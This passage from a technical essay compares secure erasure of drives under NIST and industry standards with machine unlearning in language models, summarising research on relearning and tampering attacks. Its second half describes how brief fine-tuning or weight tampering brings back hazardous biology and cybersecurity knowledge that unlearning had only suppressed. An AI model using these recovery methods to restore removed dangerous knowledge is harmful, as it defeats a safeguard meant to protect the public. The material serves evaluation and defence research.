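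Other manufacturers had good erase commands available but didn't use them. In *Amazon Echo Dot or the Reverberating Secrets of IoT Devices*, Giese and Noubir (2021) bought 86 used smart speakers on eBay and at flea markets, most of which the owners had not reset. The researchers recovered traces of Wi-Fi passwords and other private data even from speakers that owners had reset, because the data partition was unencrypted and the reset left old pages in the flash. None of the speakers used the secure-erase functions of their chips. The study can't give an exact failure rate for the reset, because the researchers assumed that any speaker without traces had never been set up. Only five speakers were in that group, so at most five successful resets could have gone uncounted.

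### What has improved

Wei and colleagues proposed a method they called scrubbing to erase single pages. A controller can't turn 0s back into 1s on one page, but it can destroy the contents by turning the remaining 1s into 0s. In their tests, this caused no errors in flash that stores one bit per cell but often damaged neighboring data in denser flash. *Page-overwrite data sanitization in 3D NAND flash*, a study of chips that stack their cells in layers, finds that overwriting a page in these chips also disturbs cells on adjacent pages.

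Scrubbing can also leave a trace of the old data. Charge slowly leaks out of flash cells, so a 0 that has been there for months is slightly weaker than one the controller has just written. Hasan and Ray (2020), in *Data Recovery from “Scrubbed” NAND Flash Storage*, stored a black-and-white picture of Einstein on a chip, baked the chip for three hours at 120°C to imitate aging, and scrubbed it. They then began erasing the block and stopped partway, when most of the weak 0s had turned into 1s but most of the strong ones had not. This gave the right value for 78% of the bits on a Toshiba chip and 54% on a Micron chip, where guessing would give about 50%. On two other chips, the erasure finished too fast to interrupt.

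By the capacity formula used earlier for hard disks, a 78% success rate gives about 1.9 bits of information per letter, enough in principle to recover much of an English text. The 54% rate is harder to interpret because an uneven mix of 0s and 1s could account for it, as with the 56% on used hard disks.

The commands for erasing a whole drive have become more thorough, at least in their specifications. Geldman and Hatfield, writing for the organization behind NVMe, an interface many current SSDs use, explain that the NVMe Sanitize command covers everything that is, was or could be user data. SNIA's *Is the Data Really Gone?* distinguishes this from a simple overwrite, which reaches only logical locations and may leave physical copies. NIST and other standards bodies now take spare capacity into account. Suhler (2024) writes in *Storage Sanitization* that a purge under the current industry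 standard must prevent recovery even if someone takes the device apart and reads the medium at a low level.

Suhler, who chairs the working group responsible for that standard, also describes a new way to check the result. Erased flash often fails the drive's error checks, so trying to read it used to produce only error messages. A recent addition to NVMe lets the owner read the flash anyway before the drive returns to normal use. Suhler (2025), in *Sanitization*, concedes that verification still can't check areas to which the drive has assigned no data, and that customers worry about bugs in the erasure firmware. The new check also relies on that firmware to return the chips' actual contents. Phone makers have turned to encryption, which makes leftover pages unreadable without the key.

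No one seems to have published a repeat of the 2011 experiment on a range of recent SSDs. A contributor to *Data remanence on solid state storage*, a cryptography mailing list discussion, wished that someone would. The reasons to trust current drives therefore come more from better standards than from evidence from dismantled drives.

### The equivalent in a neural network

Unlike a solid-state drive, a neural network's file has no hidden spare copies. It contains one current value for each weight, and anyone who has the file can read them all. When further training changes a weight, the old value is gone unless someone has kept an earlier version of the file. Any knowledge that survives unlearning must therefore be in the current weights.

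The closest equivalent to a stale page in a neural network is a mechanism that could still produce the removed answer but that normal prompting does not reach. Suppression might leave the weights that produce Susan's phone number almost unchanged and add a small adjustment that turns any question about her into a refusal. Someone who asks for the number would see the refusal, just as someone who reads address A sees zeros. A little more training, as in a relearning test, might remove the adjustment and bring the number back.

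Inspecting a network's weights is less conclusive than reading a drive's chips directly. Wei and colleagues could search every page of every chip for the fingerprints they had written to the drive, so if an unencrypted drive had none left, no digital copy of them had survived. A developer could similarly plant a made-up fact in the training data and try to make the network unlearn it, but would have no known pattern to search for in the weights. The developer would have to try to make the network produce the fact, and if one attempt failed, another might still succeed.

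## Erasure standards and how erasure is checked

Most organizations erase drives by following a written standard and trust that its methods work. Hardly anyone takes a drive apart to read the chips before getting rid of it. The best-known American standard is NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (SP 800-88), first published in 2006 and revised in 2014 and September 2025. Ramaswamy Chandramouli of NIST and Eric Hibbard of Samsung Semiconductor wrote the latest version, Revision 2. NIST intends the guide for federal agencies, except for their national security systems, but anyone may use it.

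### Infeasible for whom

In 2006, NIST asked only for "reasonable assurance that the data may not be easily retrieved and reconstructed", without specifying who might try to retrieve the data or with what tools. The current definition at least raises that question by requiring that access be infeasible for a given level of effort. NIST's glossary entry for *sanitize* also includes definitions from the agency's other publications, some of which require that recovery be "not possible". No test could establish this, because a tester can only try known recovery methods. A usable standard therefore has to state which recovery methods an erasure must withstand, as NIST's three sanitization methods do.

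| Method | Recovery it must prevent | The medium afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Simple recovery through the interface that any user has | Usable |
| Purge | Recovery with state-of-the-art laboratory techniques | Potentially reusable |
| Destroy | Recovery with state-of-the-art laboratory techniques | Unusable for storage |

A device can count as cleared even if the data is still on it. Many phones and office machines offer only a factory reset, which may delete the pointers to the files but leave the files. NIST's July 2025 draft accepted such a reset as a clear, provided the user interface does not help recover the data. The final version does too, according to a section-by-section summary by BitRaser, which sells erasure software. By this standard, the people who reset their smart speakers before Giese and Noubir bought them may have cleared them properly, even though traces of their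 Wi-Fi passwords were still in the flash memory.

A purge must prevent data recovery even in a laboratory, and NIST's draft gives a nation-state as an example of who might have one. Overwriting with ordinary write commands can only clear a drive, because those commands reach only the addresses that the user can see. A dedicated command that makes the drive overwrite all its own storage may purge it. NIST considers that overwriting typically hinders recovery even in a laboratory. It ranks an ordinary overwrite as the weaker method almost entirely because it misses parts of the drive, rather than because it leaves magnetic traces.

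By definition, destroying a drive protects the data no better than purging it. Destruction is for media that nobody will reuse, or that have failed and no longer respond to commands. A broken drive may still hold readable data. According to the draft, bending a device, cutting it or shooting a hole through it can leave portions that a laboratory could read. NIST now restricts even shredding and pulverizing to the least sensitive data, and IEEE 2883, an industry standard for erasing storage, does not approve them. SNIA, an association of storage companies, explains that a two-millimeter square of platter can contain large amounts of recoverable data. At the bit size that Lantz gave for a 2023 hard disk, a piece that size has room for about eight billion bits, or one gigabyte, on each face. Reading a loose fragment would be slow and difficult because no drive could spin it, but purging and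 destruction are supposed to withstand that kind of effort.

The final version is also stricter about degaussing. In the July draft, NIST still called it a potential destruction technique, but in the September text NIST wrote that it "does not currently constitute a destroy sanitization technique" (quoted by Connolly in *NIST 800-88 Rev.2*, an article for the erasure company Blancco). Some newer magnetic disks need a stronger field than existing degaussers can produce. A degausser that is too weak may still break the drive's mechanism, and the owner could easily mistake the broken drive for an erased one.

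An organization chooses among the methods based on how sensitive the data are and whether the device will leave its control. It then chooses a technique based on the type of device. According to Connolly's summary of the advice, purging suits any device that stays in the organization, as well as any that leaves if its data are of low or moderate sensitivity. Devices that leave should be destroyed if their data are highly sensitive. NIST's draft allowed owners of moderately sensitive data to only clear the device and accept that a skilled person might retrieve some of the data. In the final text, NIST added that purge should replace clear whenever possible.

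### The end of the multi-pass overwrite

For years, people judged an erasure by its number of overwriting passes. DoD 5220.22-M, the Defense Department's operating manual for its industrial security program, became associated with a three-pass overwrite. Ignyte, a compliance company, also describes a seven-pass version. Gutmann's sequence had 35 passes, and NIST mentions procedures with as many as 39. The Defense Department later stopped prescribing overwrite patterns in the manual, according to BitRaser, but erasure programs kept the manual's name in their menus.

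NIST moved away from pass counts in stages. In 2006 it stated that one overwrite was adequate to clear ATA disks, then the usual kind in personal computers, if they were made after 2001 and held more than 15 gigabytes. Blancco quotes this and a broader NIST statement from 2014, that a single pass of zeros "typically hinders recovery" from magnetic media even in a laboratory. Wright, Kleiman and Sundhar's microscope tests support the 2006 statement but can't have been the reason for it, because they were published two years later.

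NIST's wording became firmer in 2025, when its draft advised owners to avoid multi-pass procedures because they achieve "very little confidentiality protection", and to purge or destroy the device if they want more. The list of changes in the final version states more mildly that a clear does not need several passes. NIST included this statement specifically to counter the old Defense Department wording. According to BitRaser, an organization may still make extra passes if a contract requires them, but they don't turn a clear into a purge.

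On a hard disk, a second pass goes to the same addresses as the first, so it does not reach sectors that the drive has taken out of use or areas hidden from the operating system. On the solid-state drives that Wei and colleagues tested, a second pass often did help, but on one of them even 20 passes were not enough. Owners cannot tell whether repetition will work on their drive, so NIST's advice to switch to another method is sound for solid-state drives too.

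Revision 2 omits the 2014 edition's appendix of instructions for each type of device. For techniques other than cryptographic erase, which destroys an encryption key, NIST now refers organizations to IEEE 2883, National Security Agency specifications, or another standard they have approved. Storage changes quickly, and the 2014 instructions had gone eleven years without an update. The guide now mainly covers how to run an erasure program, including who decides on a method, who checks the result and what records they keep.

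### Did the procedure finish, and did it work?

NIST's 2014 edition defined verification as testing the medium to make sure that nobody could read the information. Revision 2 narrows this to checking that the technique ran to completion, using the status that the tool reports, any errors or anomalies, and the health of the device. For a destroyed drive, the verifier inspects the pieces. NIST no longer considers it necessary to read back the contents, in full or by sampling, unless the organization requires it. Two years before Revision 2, slides from SNIA (2023) still included reading some or all of the device as an ordinary step, to confirm that a known pattern was gone.

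A simple calculation shows what sampling can and can't find. Suppose a fraction $f$ of the sectors that the interface can reach still hold old data, and an auditor reads $n$ of them at random. The chance of missing all the old data is

$$(1-f)^n.$$

If 1% of the sectors survived, a sample of 300 would miss them only about 5% of the time. If one sector in 10,000 survived, the auditor would need about 30,000 reads for the same confidence, which would take a few minutes on a hard disk. Sampling would easily have caught drive B in the 2011 experiment. All its data remained, but it reported a successful erasure, so a check of the completion status alone would have passed it.

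But the formula covers only sectors that the interface can reach. The two worst phone chips in Fukami's tests kept more than 99% of their data but returned only zeros, so an auditor could have read every address without noticing. Sampling therefore catches gross failures on any drive but misses the typical failure of flash memory. Although this is some reason not to rely on sampling, it takes so little effort that it is still worth doing, especially for a drive model that nobody has tested independently.

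Validation is the decision to accept or reject the erasure, based on the verification results and the sensitivity of the data. After a rejection, the next step is to try another technique or a stronger method. Accepting the erasure means accepting the remaining risk because the effort needed to recover the data now seems high enough.

NIST lists five reasons to doubt an erasure that appears to have finished. Part of the device's storage may have become inaccessible through the interface, even though the device seems fully functional. The method may be wrong for the medium, as when someone degausses a solid-state drive. The staff may lack the right qualifications, or their equipment may be badly calibrated. The result may fall short of the organization's own minimum. The draft's example is a shredder that works perfectly but cuts an optical disc into pieces 50% larger than the organization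 allows. The erasure may also have covered too little, as when someone overwrites only the visible addresses of a drive that has spare capacity.

These are sensible grounds for suspicion, and an auditor can check most of them from paperwork. None of them covers faulty firmware that wrongly reports a successful erasure. Reading back some of the contents would expose a fault as obvious as drive B's. But if the firmware returns zeros while the old data are still on the chips, an owner who can't read the chips directly has to rely on the manufacturer.

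### Vendors and certificates

Dedicated erase commands reach more of the storage than an overwrite can, but the owner has to trust that the vendor implemented them as expected. In its draft, NIST acknowledges that it may be difficult or impossible for users to be certain what a command does inside the device. It suggests that buyers ask vendors which areas each command leaves untouched, how long it should take, and what any validation testing found. Buyers have the most leverage before the purchase, and NIST wants an organization's policy to specify the assurances that its vendors must give.

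A vendor's assurance can be truthful even though the erasure it describes may be incomplete. The draft includes a model statement for an imaginary "Acme hard drive" that uses cryptographic erase. If this drive finds a defect in a place where it keeps a key, it tries to rewrite that place, and it reports success if the rest of the operation worked, even if the rewrite failed. An old copy of the key might therefore remain in the defective spot. Owners could learn this by reading the statement closely, but few will.

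After the erasure, someone fills in a certificate for each device. It lists the manufacturer, model and serial number, the method and technique, the software tool and its version, and how staff verified the result. The person responsible signs it and gives their name and position, the date and the place. According to Connolly, the 2025 version adds a mention of validation. Slides from SNIA (2022) accurately describe such records as evidence of the action an organization has taken. A certificate for drive B would have been complete and correct in every field even though all the data was still on the drive.

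Certificates cover only the devices that reach the person doing the erasing. NIST's draft points out that if an organization loses track of its devices before that stage, its certificates show that it sanitized particular devices, but not whether it sanitized all of them.

### Devices that nobody erased

Most of the known leaks from discarded equipment happened because nobody erased the device properly, or at all. In Garfinkel and Shelat's 2003 study of secondhand drives, more than half of the working drives still held recoverable files. Their former owners had not erased them even to the clear level, so recovering the files took only ordinary software and no particular skill. The study shows what a buyer could expect to find, but not how common recoverable files were among all discarded drives, since careful owners may destroy theirs or never sell them.

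Later purchases had similar results. In 2019 Josh Frantz of the security company Rapid7 bought 85 used computers, drives, phones and memory cards from shops in Wisconsin, several of which had promised to wipe donated equipment. Only two of the devices had been properly erased, and only three were encrypted. Connolly cites a 2026 Blancco survey in which over 30% of enterprises had suffered a data leak in the previous year, and a third of those leaks came from redeployed devices that still contained data. These figures deserve some caution because Blancco sells erasure software, and the survey could include only leaks that companies had noticed.

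The most expensive example involved Morgan Stanley. To retire thousands of hard drives and servers, its wealth management business hired a moving and storage company with no experience in destroying data. The movers sold many of the devices to another company, and some ended up on an internet auction site with customers' personal data still on them. The firm never got most of the devices back. It also lost track of 42 servers while replacing equipment at local offices. The office equipment could encrypt its contents, but the firm had left encryption off for years.

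The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, fined two Morgan Stanley banks $60 million in October 2020 over the closure of two data centers in 2016. In September 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined the firm another $35 million, saying it had failed to protect the information of about 15 million customers. Overwriting the devices once would have protected most of these customers from buyers at online auctions. The movers sold the devices without erasing them, so a better erasure technique would have made no difference. The bank needed someone to check the list of retired devices against the list of erased ones.

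### Erasing part of a device and part of a model

NIST advises against erasing only part of a device where there is a choice, because sensitive data may have spread outside the chosen area, for instance into a block that the drive later took out of use. Dedicated erase commands generally work on the whole device, so a partial erasure has to rely on ordinary reads and writes and misses any data they can't reach. Some encrypted drives use a separate key for each partition, so the owner can delete one key and keep the others, but this fails if any of the data had already moved outside that partition.

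The NIST draft describes a case where partial erasure is reasonable. When one of several customers sharing a data center drive leaves, wiping the whole drive would destroy the other customers' data. The operator may choose to erase only the departing customer's data because the drive stays in the operator's possession, customers can reach it only through interface commands, and the operator trusts the erasure mechanism for that particular drive. NIST adds that partial erasure is worth considering if the alternative is to erase nothing.

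A developer who wants a model to unlearn something is always in the operator's position, because wiping all the weights would leave no model. How far NIST's conditions hold depends on how the developer releases the model. A company that runs the model on its own servers keeps possession of the weights and can limit customers to the interface, while one that publishes the weights gives up both protections. Either way, the company needs a reason to trust the unlearning method.

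The drive's operator can also list the blocks that hold the departing customer's files, and can normally overwrite them with zeros without changing neighboring files. A developer who more aggressively changes the weights that produce Susan's phone number may remove more of it, but will probably also damage more of what the model learned from the retain set, because the model uses the same weights for both.

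NIST can also assume that an organization knows where its sensitive information is. The draft treats finding it as a necessary first step outside the guide's scope. In a neural network, finding it is a large part of the problem. If an owner can't erase the target data "surgically", the draft suggests erasing all the user data on the device. The equivalent for a model is discarding the weights and retraining without the forget set, which unlearning is meant to avoid.

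### Testing a model for clear and for purge

NIST's methods can still help describe what a test of unlearning has shown. Suppose a developer has tried to remove Susan's number from a model. Testers type 10,000 prompts into the chat window, including the opening words of the original sentence, and the number never appears. This resembles a test for clear, because the testers used only the interface that every user has. The developer then gives the weights to a second team, which can examine the network's internal activity, alter the weights and train the model further. If this team also fails to recover the number using the best techniques available, the result resembles passing a test for purge.

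The comparison with clear is loose because an auditor with enough time can read every address on a drive, but nobody can try every prompt on a model. A model may also answer the same prompt differently each time, while an address returns the same contents on every reading. If the 10,000 prompts were a random sample of what users type, finding no leaks would indicate, with 95% confidence, a leak rate below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a million such prompts could still produce about 300 leaks. The rate may be higher for someone trying to get the number, because their prompts won't be random.

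The comparison with purge has a different weakness. A forensic laboratory that reads a letter off a chip can be sure that the letter was there, without checking a second drive. Further training, however, can add information to a model as well as bring out what it already holds. If the second team trains the model on pages about Susan and it then produces her number, the model may have learned the number from those pages. To find out, the team would have to give the retrained reference model the same training and compare the two.

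The two tests are also less distinct for models than for drives, because some companies let customers fine-tune a model through the ordinary interface without seeing its weights. For such a model, even a test for clear would have to include further training, because any customer can do it.

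## Unlearned language models that recover facts after brief training

Unlearned language models usually pass tests that use only prompts. They refuse, change the subject or score no better than chance on questions about the forget set. In a relearning test, researchers train the model a little more and then ask again. In 2024 experiments, the models recovered most of the answers, including answers that were not in the extra training text. Some methods from 2025 and 2026 resist relearning much better, though so far only against limited amounts of training.

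### How the common methods change the weights

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse on the forget set, so each correction to the weights makes the text less probable. Used alone, it soon damages the model's other knowledge. Developers therefore add a retain term and minimize

$$L = -L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{retain}},$$

where $L_{\text{forget}}$ and $L_{\text{retain}}$ are the ordinary losses on the two sets and $\alpha$ sets how much the retain set counts. This version is called gradient difference. The loss on a text keeps growing as its probability approaches zero, so $-L_{\text{forget}}$ can always go lower and the procedure has no natural stopping point.

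Negative preference optimization (NPO) slows down by itself. Preference training normally teaches a model to favor the better of two answers. NPO uses only the worse one, and treats every text $x$ in the forget set as a rejected answer:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right)\right].$$

Here $\pi_\theta(x)$ is the text's probability under the current model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is its probability under the original model, $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a setting. If $r$ is the current probability divided by the original, each correction is the gradient ascent correction multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. This factor starts at 1 and shrinks as the text becomes less probable. For a text of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a $\beta$ of 0.1, the factor is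 below 1% once each token is a third as probable as it was. NPO therefore does less damage than gradient ascent, but it nearly stops once the text is improbable, even if the weights still contain the information.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) disrupts the model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer while the network processes a text. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced the method. It minimizes

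$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\|h - c\,u\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\|h - h_0\|^2,$$

where $h$ is the activation at a chosen layer, $h_0$ is what the original model had there, $u$ is a fixed random direction and $c$ sets the strength. On text from the forget set, the later layers receive something close to noise. On other text they receive roughly what they did before. The benchmark in the paper's title, WMDP, consists of multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and many relearning tests use it.

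### How an answer can survive

These losses depend only on the model's output or on its activations at one point in the network, so they can fall while much of the mechanism that produces the answer stays intact. After RMU, for example, the later layers may still be able to turn a normal activation into the right answer. If so, a small correction that cancels the noise would let the model give that answer again.

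Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, offer an explanation for why unlearned text can return after gradient ascent or NPO. Both methods make each token less probable given the tokens before it, but associations between parts of a text can remain. They trained a model to memorize strings of common first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" recurred, then made it unlearn the strings until it never produced the pair. Next, they trained it on the same strings cut off after "Anthony", so that "Mark" never followed. If the pair had occurred seven times in the original strings, 17 steps of this training brought "Mark" back in all 100 test prompts. With three occurrences it returned in 23%, and with one it never did. The shortened strings therefore did not teach the pair by themselves, and restored it only where the original training had made the association strong.

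A geometric account comes from Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. An activation is a list of thousands of numbers, but most of the variation between texts lies along a few directions. Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning mainly moves the activations along these dominant directions, and that relearning often reverses more than 90% of the movement. In a simplified model, they derive the share reversed after $T$ training steps as

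$$R_k \approx 1 - \exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T),$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along direction $k$ and $c$ is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance takes a hundred times as many steps to reverse. Common unlearning methods thus make most of their changes where a little training can most easily undo them.

A survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), gives another reason. NPO leaves the weights at a sharp minimum of the loss, where a small change in any of several directions raises the loss again. The usual remedy, sharpness-aware minimization, trains the model to keep its loss low even under the worst small change to the weights. Xiao and colleagues found that it helped only slightly and inconsistently, so sharpness is probably not the main problem.

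### Training on some facts and testing on others

Retraining an unlearned model on the forget set can itself supply the answers. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that avoids this. They start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Had it dated from 1949 instead, the weights after unlearning should be no different, apart from the chance variation between training runs. In information theory, this means that the mutual information between the weights and the answer is zero:

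$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0,$$

where $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ the original weights and $U$ the unlearning method.

No one can calculate this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it. They collect facts that reveal little about one another. For instance, knowing that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975 does not help anyone date the release of Pac-Man. They unlearn all the facts, retrain the model on four fifths of them and test it on the remaining fifth. If unlearning removed the facts, retraining should not improve the model's score on that fifth. But if unlearning only trained the model to suppress such facts in general, retraining on some of them may undo the suppression for all.

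Most experiments used Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta with eight billion weights. Each set of facts had 628 items for training and 157 for testing. The sets covered dates of 20th-century events, general exam questions, WMDP questions without near-duplicates, and invented birthdays. The unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, all tuned so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%. Deeb and Roger used plain sentences for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, so that a result would not depend on one wording.

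Deeb and Roger report a recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on the test facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, the rate was at least 88% for every method. This slightly overstates how much knowledge was recovered, since guessing among four choices scores 25%. If the original model scored 68%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of about 60%. After subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores, the unlearned model would have about 81% of the original's knowledge. Stronger unlearning did not help much. On the historical dates, they applied RMU so forcefully that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, and retraining still recovered most of the dates.

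They also checked that the test could detect knowledge known to be present. They taught a model invented birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half, which left whatever the first half had stored intact. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, while accuracy on the others stayed at 82%. Retraining on some of the unlearned birthdays raised accuracy on the rest to 83%.

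A failure to recover anything is weaker evidence. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, Deeb and Roger would expect retraining on some facts to leave the rest hidden. Their design also requires independent facts, which rules out most abilities, such as programming, because they can't be divided into two parts that reveal nothing about each other.

### Facts from pretraining and facts added later

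The results for the invented birthdays differed from all the others. These facts were not in any model's pretraining data, so Deeb and Roger added them by fine-tuning before applying unlearning. The recovery rate was still high after RMU, but it was below 35%, close to chance, after gradient difference or training on wrong answers. These two methods seem to have removed the facts, or at least hidden them from this test.

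In an earlier version of the experiment, the model did recover the unlearned birthdays. That dataset accidentally gave a few people with the same name different birthdays. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared. The contrast between pretraining and fine-tuning therefore rests on one invented dataset whose result changed when Deeb and Roger corrected a small flaw. Hu and colleagues found that fine-tuned facts can also return. They used invented authors, whose books a model can learn about only from fine-tuning. After unlearning, their model gave one book's title as "Tensor Law", but after training on text about the author's other book, it gave the original title, "Le Petit Sultan".

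The contrast slightly resembles the effect of storage time on disks and memory chips, but the causes are different. A memory cell changes physically just by holding a value, whereas a stored file of weights does not change, so a fact learned in January is as easy to remove in December if nobody has trained the model in between. The difference must lie in the training. A famous date appears in many texts and phrasings, and later training may build on the same weights. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes more superficial changes, which are easier to reverse. Their experiment can't separate the effect of repetition from the effect of later training.

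Someone who tests erasure on a tape written a minute earlier will overestimate how well it works on a tape that has held its data for years. Likewise, a developer who tests unlearning on freshly added facts may overestimate how well it works on facts from pretraining. This risk is common because many unlearning benchmarks use invented facts to ensure that no model already knows them.

### Training on text without the answers

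Hu and colleagues showed that the extra training need not include any part of the forget set, and called this benign relearning. In their WMDP experiment, they trained unlearned models on general public articles about the subject, after checking that the articles did not directly answer the test questions. Another language model graded the answers to 70 questions from 1 to 10. The original model averaged 5.92. When unlearning and relearning changed only a small set of added weights, gradient ascent lowered the score to 1.67 and relearning raised it to 5.2. With NPO, the score was 1 after unlearning and 5.08 after relearning.

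These scores do not prove that the answers were still in the weights, because an article can help a model infer an answer without stating it, and a grader may reward a reply for being fluent and relevant. An experiment with a Harry Potter novel provides stronger evidence. Hu and colleagues made a model memorize an excerpt, used gradient ascent to remove it, and then trained the model on general facts about the characters. After this training, the model completed passages from the excerpt much more accurately than before, although the facts could not have taught it Rowling's exact sentences.

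*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) suggests that topic matters less than Hu and colleagues thought. Training on text about the same people in a different format did not restore the forgotten answers, but training on text about other people in the same format did. This fits the idea that unlearning often teaches a model not to answer questions in a certain format. It may help explain why Deeb and Roger's retraining worked so well, since their training and test facts had the same format.

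### Models that withstand prompts but not training

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared eight unlearning methods on the same model, a version of Llama 3. The researchers attacked 65 unlearned models in 11 ways. Five of the attacks searched for effective prompts. The others, called model tampering, changed the activations or the weights, and the fine-tuning attacks among them used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions for some of the methods, and a separate conversation score out of 1.

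| Model | After unlearning | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Conversation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

Representation rerouting shows why tests that use prompts and tests that use further training need separate reports. It was almost perfect when tested with prompts and would have nearly passed the equivalent of a NIST test for "clear", but it failed the equivalent of a test for "purge" within 16 training steps. For six of the eight methods, even one step raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points. Tamper attack resistance withstood the training, but the model could hardly write a fluent sentence.

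The fine-tuning attacks also did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models, and on 60 after the UK AI Security Institute added its own prompt attacks. A relearning test may therefore be useful even for a model that users can only prompt, as a cautious estimate of what future prompts might recover.

### Is relearning just learning?

Sixteen steps of training on biology papers could have taught the models some biology. The same objection applies to *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), in which Xu, Yue and colleagues used six methods to make models unlearn paper abstracts and computer code, then trained the models once on the entire forget set. With two of the methods, accuracy on the forget set returned to about 77%, compared with 78.9% before unlearning. The models had just seen the answers, so this result alone can't show whether they recovered hidden knowledge or learned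 it again.

Xu and colleagues' other results are harder to explain as ordinary learning. After many unlearning requests in a row, some models broke down on everything, including the retain set. Brief training restored their general performance, but prompts, worked examples and quantization (storing the weights with fewer digits) did not. The training must have repaired a network that was still largely intact, because it was too brief to rebuild a language model from nothing.

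The control, as with Susan's number, is to give the retrained reference model the same training. If $F$ stands for the extra training and $\text{Acc}$ for accuracy on the facts in question, the evidence of residual knowledge is the difference

$$\text{Acc}\big(F(M_{\text{unlearned}})\big) - \text{Acc}\big(F(M_{\text{reference}})\big).$$

Deeb and Roger gave the same retraining to a model that had never seen the birthdays, and its accuracy reached at most 31.2%. That is slightly above the 25% expected from guessing, but they picked the best result from several settings, which tends to inflate it. The retraining evidently taught almost nothing about the test facts.

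The control can't always stay so close to chance. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) tested networks that store facts as links between people, places and things. After training on data without the forgotten facts, even the retrained reference model recovered some of them, presumably because the remaining links made them easier to infer. Without this control, that recovery would have counted against the unlearning method.

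*UNO* (2025) applied the comparison to image generators. On celebrity photographs, every unlearned model produced the forgotten kind of image more readily than the control after the same training, but on handwritten digits every one produced it less readily. These results come from single runs with 128 images per measurement, so the exact size of the differences is uncertain. A result below the control is not a perfect success either, because the model still differs from one that never saw the data, and an observer could use that difference to tell that someone had removed something.

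For a large language model, a true control means pretraining again from scratch. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, did this with models of up to about a billion weights, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They trained a control without most medical text, then measured how much medical text each model needed to predict such text as well as a model trained on everything. At the largest size, the control needed only about 100,000 tokens, or about 150,000 after they applied the unlearning method RMU to it. Because the control caught up very quickly without any hidden medical training, speed alone is poor evidence of residual knowledge.

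*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) explains why the speed at which a model recovers a fact can be a poor measure of how much information about it remains in the weights. In one example, the model is a single number whose sign is the secret answer. Later training can shrink the number until it has almost no effect on the output, but the sign still reveals the whole answer. In another example, the model contains no information about the answer and learns it in one step.

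Researchers compared two versions of a 6.9-billion-weight model, one trained on data that included hazardous biology text and one trained with that text filtered out. Rescaling some of the weights, without changing either model's output, made the unfiltered model relearn more slowly than the filtered one. After the opposite rescaling, the filtered model matched the unfiltered one on the training questions. On new questions it still scored 54% against 60%, though the gap had been about 15 points before. With only three runs each, the remaining 6 points may be due to chance.

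Deeb and Roger's design largely avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on speed. It tests whether the model gives answers that the training text did not supply and that nobody could have guessed. Any such answers were already in the weights, but if none appear, the tester has learned only that this amount and method of training did not bring them out.

### Newer methods that hold up longer

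*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that models unlearned with RMU, an older method, regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on the WMDP benchmark after modest retraining. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes even state-of-the-art methods as vulnerable within dozens of training steps.

Xiao and colleagues achieved the best scores on the split-fact test. Their method, minor component unlearning, leaves the dominant directions out of the unlearning loss, so the changes fall mostly where retraining is slow to reverse them. It works best with two existing techniques, MLP breaking and collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR). MLP breaking pushes the output of certain parts of the network away from its original direction, and CIR removes the dominant directions from each weight update. The figures below are accuracies on the test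 facts before and after retraining on the other four fifths of the facts.

| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Historical dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| RMU | 28.7% → 54.6% | 26.7% → 49.8% | 33.0% → 64.3% |
| MLP breaking | 27.3% → 55.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% | 27.0% → 51.5% |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 32.7% → 39.4% |
| The same with minor component unlearning | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

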